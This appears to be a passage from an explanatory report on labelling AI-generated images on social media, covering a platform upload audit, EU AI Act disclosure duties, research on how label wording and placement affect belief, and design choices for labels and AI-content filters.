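The researchers also downloaded their own posts, as far as each platform allowed, to see which signals had survived. Most had been lost. Those that survived were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file.

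Losing the signals matters most when people repost pictures. If someone saves a labelled picture from one platform and uploads it to another, the second platform finds no metadata and has to rely on a watermark, a detector or the new uploader's word. Even a platform that reads every signal perfectly will miss pictures whose signals another platform has stripped.

This test used one account, one prompt and one day, so a different batch could give noticeably different results. The files were also easier cases than many real posts, because they came straight from the generator and nobody had tried to remove the signals.

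Labelling seems to have improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier upload test by Mantzarlis in 2026, in which YouTube labelled about half of the posts, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. That test used files from only three companies, so better labelling probably doesn't explain all of Instagram's rise from 14% to 82%. YouTube's labels also became much more common on videos uploaded from July 2026, soon after it introduced its new detector.

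### What the law requires

Two of the four duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act concern AI-generated pictures. Companies must mark their generators' output, and people and organisations that use a generator professionally must visibly disclose any deepfake they make with it. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but companies had four more months to start marking the output of generators already on the market.

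That period ended on 2 December. A company that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Officials were still drafting common technical standards for the marks that day, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Poland's enforcement office, the first in the EU to be fully set up, started work on 28 October. It can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them.

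The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "deepfake" more broadly than most people would. The person or event shown doesn't have to exist, as long as it plausibly could, and the maker doesn't have to intend to deceive. A realistic picture of an invented politician giving a speech could therefore qualify. The Commission excludes a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and a cartoon of a historical event, because neither would pass for a real recording. Removing a passer-by from the background usually doesn't make a picture a deepfake, but heavier AI editing of a news photograph might.

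For art, satire and fiction, the maker still has to disclose a deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the audience can easily tell what kind of work it is. Someone who sees a picture in a news feed rather than a gallery may not expect it to be art.

Two exemptions in the AI Act leave a large gap in labelling on social media. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons has no duty to disclose it, even if they post it publicly. Platforms that only host other people's content don't have to label it, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels as one optional way to do so. A hobbyist's fake photograph of a riot may therefore carry a hidden mark from the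 generator while nobody has a clear legal duty to tell viewers it is AI-generated.

The European Commission also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed it, according to the Commission's list. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the part for companies that offer generators, but neither Midjourney nor xAI, which makes Grok, was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show regulators how they do it.

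China requires labels on all types of AI-generated content in public online spaces, and Gao and colleagues describe it as the only country with such a nationwide rule. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, will require large platforms to show users any provenance data a file contains.

### How the wording changes what people understand

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may mislead people. In 2023 Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested possible terms on about 5,000 people in five countries, including the United States, India and China. People associated "AI generated" and "generated with an AI tool" with content that AI had made, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

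Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues argued in a 2024 essay that a platform has to decide whether it wants to tell viewers how an image was made or whether it is misleading before choosing a label's wording. Labelling a harmless generated landscape "manipulated" will make people suspect a deception that isn't there. If a fake photograph of a bombing is labelled "AI-generated", people learn how it was made but have to work out for themselves that the bombing never happened.

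These studies are mainly of historical interest as a guide to the exact wording of labels, because people in 2026 have seen far more AI labels than people had in 2023. The distinction between how an image was made and whether it misleads still applies. Meta's trouble with "Made with AI" came from a third issue, how much of the picture AI had made.

### Belief after a warning

In an experiment published in 2025, Dilrukshi Gamage and colleagues showed 911 people social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. People who saw a label were more likely to think the content was AI-generated, but how much they trusted the label depended on its design.

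People can be influenced by something even when they know it is fake. In three experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), people watched a deepfake video of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. The video still affected how guilty they thought the person was, even when they believed the warning.

The experiments used videos of confessions, which are unusually vivid, so a labelled still picture may have a weaker effect. But the results are a strong reason not to treat a label as a remedy for a picture that harms the person in it. Someone whose face appears in a fake picture of a crime needs the platform to remove it.

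### Belief in whatever has no label

When a platform labels some fakes, people may assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect for news headlines in 2020. In an experiment with more than 5,000 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared in a second experiment, where some true headlines were marked as verified.

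Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with pictures in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. When labels were in use, people were more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled pictures and less likely to believe true claims beside pictures with an AI label.

This is a serious problem on platforms that label as unevenly as the four in the audit. Two thirds of the deepfakes from the risk searches had no label, and those are the posts that would gain credibility. The headline experiment suggests that marking verified photographs as well as generated ones could help. Signed records from cameras could provide those marks, but so few photographs have them that most real pictures would be unmarked for now.

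The effect would also shrink if viewers knew how incomplete labelling is. A platform could say in the explanation behind each label that many AI-generated posts are unlabelled. There is no evidence yet on whether people would read or remember the explanation.

### Fewer likes for labelled posts

Rijsbosch and colleagues report that two studies from 2026, one by Carney, Riveros and Tully and the other by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, found that people can engage less with posts that carry an AI label. Gamage and colleagues, however, found no significant change in people's willingness to like, comment on or share a post. The effect may depend on the kind of post and on what viewers want from the person who made it.

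If labels do reduce engagement, creators who follow a platform's rule and declare AI use lose some of their audience, and could avoid that loss by not declaring it. That could discourage declarations, which would matter because uploaders supplied roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok in the audit.

Lower engagement can be what viewers want, since some people scroll past labelled pictures to avoid AI-generated content. The drop is harder to justify when an illustrator drew the picture and generated only the background, and the label doesn't mention the illustrator's part. Labels also lower people's estimates of a picture's price and of the skill behind it.

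### Choices for someone designing a label

**Process or harm.** A label about process is easier to apply consistently, because software can read a file's history but can't reliably tell whether a picture deceives anyone. A label about harm is more useful to viewers, but someone has to judge each case. The safest arrangement is for software to add "AI-generated" automatically and for human reviewers or fact-checkers to add "This event did not happen" to the few pictures that need it. Rijsbosch and colleagues noticed that pictures can also do harm without meeting the legal definition of a deepfake, such as plainly stylised AI pictures of politicians.

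A single "AI" label doesn't distinguish a photo with a lamp post removed from an image of an invented street. The EU has published icons that makers of deepfakes may use, and PPC Land lists three: a basic one, one for fully generated content and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that, in the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it. That is a reason to add words, but it doesn't show that people understand the difference between "modified" and "generated".

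Two grades are probably enough. A five-grade scale would need information that most files don't contain, and uploaders would disagree about where their pictures belong. A short note can add detail, such as "Photograph by the poster, background generated".

A label can be based on the uploader's word, signals in the file, or a detector's judgement. Uploaders know the most about how an image was made, but they also have the most to gain from not disclosing it. Signals in the file are trustworthy when present. A detector can judge files that have lost their signals, but it makes more mistakes. A platform can use all three if it tells viewers which one a label is based on. TikTok and Instagram already distinguish labels added by creators from those added by the platform. "The uploader says AI made this" and "Our software flagged this as possibly made by AI" deserve different amounts of trust,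 and viewers can tell them apart only if the wording differs.

Labels in a post's description have little effect on people who scroll past. For professional users who must disclose a deepfake, the European Commission doesn't accept a notice that is easy to miss, such as one under several layers of menus. A platform could reasonably apply the same standard to realistic pictures and leave notes about minor retouching in the description.

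False labels become a large problem when real pictures greatly outnumber generated ones. Suppose people upload a million pictures a day, of which 20,000 are AI-generated. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would correctly label 16,000 pictures and wrongly label 9,800, so almost four in ten labels would be wrong. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1%, that share would fall to about 6%.

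YouTube lets creators remove a detector's label but not one based on firmer evidence. This rule suits these numbers, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels. A compromise would be to let the uploader replace the label with a statement under their own name, such as "The uploader says that no AI was used", and to have a person review posts that reach a large audience.

Uploaders should be able to appeal signal-based labels too. Souza's complaint would have failed if the file's record were treated as final, because the dispute was about what the record meant. An uploader in that position should be able to change "generated" to "edited" by showing the original photograph.

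### Filters for seeing less AI

Some platforms let people reduce the amount of AI-generated content they see. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists several measures, including a Pinterest option that limits AI content in a user's feed. Snapchat has announced that it will stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short public videos. Users won't have to change a setting, but people who like such videos won't have a choice. LinkedIn lets people report AI slop in comments after it has been posted. The filters on Pixiv and Adobe Stock depend on uploaders declaring whether their images are AI-generated.

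Nobody has published a measurement of how well the social media filters work. The audit gives some idea of their limits, because a filter can hide only the pictures that a platform recognises. If 200 of the 1,000 posts in a feed were AI-generated and the platform recognised 61% of them, as in the upload test, a filter that hid every recognised post would remove 122. That would leave 78 among 878 posts, so the AI share would fall from 20% to about 9%. If the platform recognised only a third, the share would fall to about 14%.

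The AI posts left after filtering would be the ones without usable signals, many of them from people who wanted to avoid a label. Users who switch the filter on may trust these posts more than before, for the same reason that people trust unlabelled pictures. Platforms can reduce this risk by calling the option "see less AI" instead of "no AI", so that users don't expect it to remove everything.

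Wrong labels do more harm when a filter relies on them. A photographer loses some credibility when a picture is labelled "AI info", but if a filter hides the picture, viewers don't see it at all. A filter that treats every use of a generative tool alike will hide photographs with a removed blemish along with pictures generated entirely by a model. Users who object to AI images may not mind the removed blemish, so a good filter would offer separate settings for generated and edited pictures. It can do this only if the labels distinguish between them.
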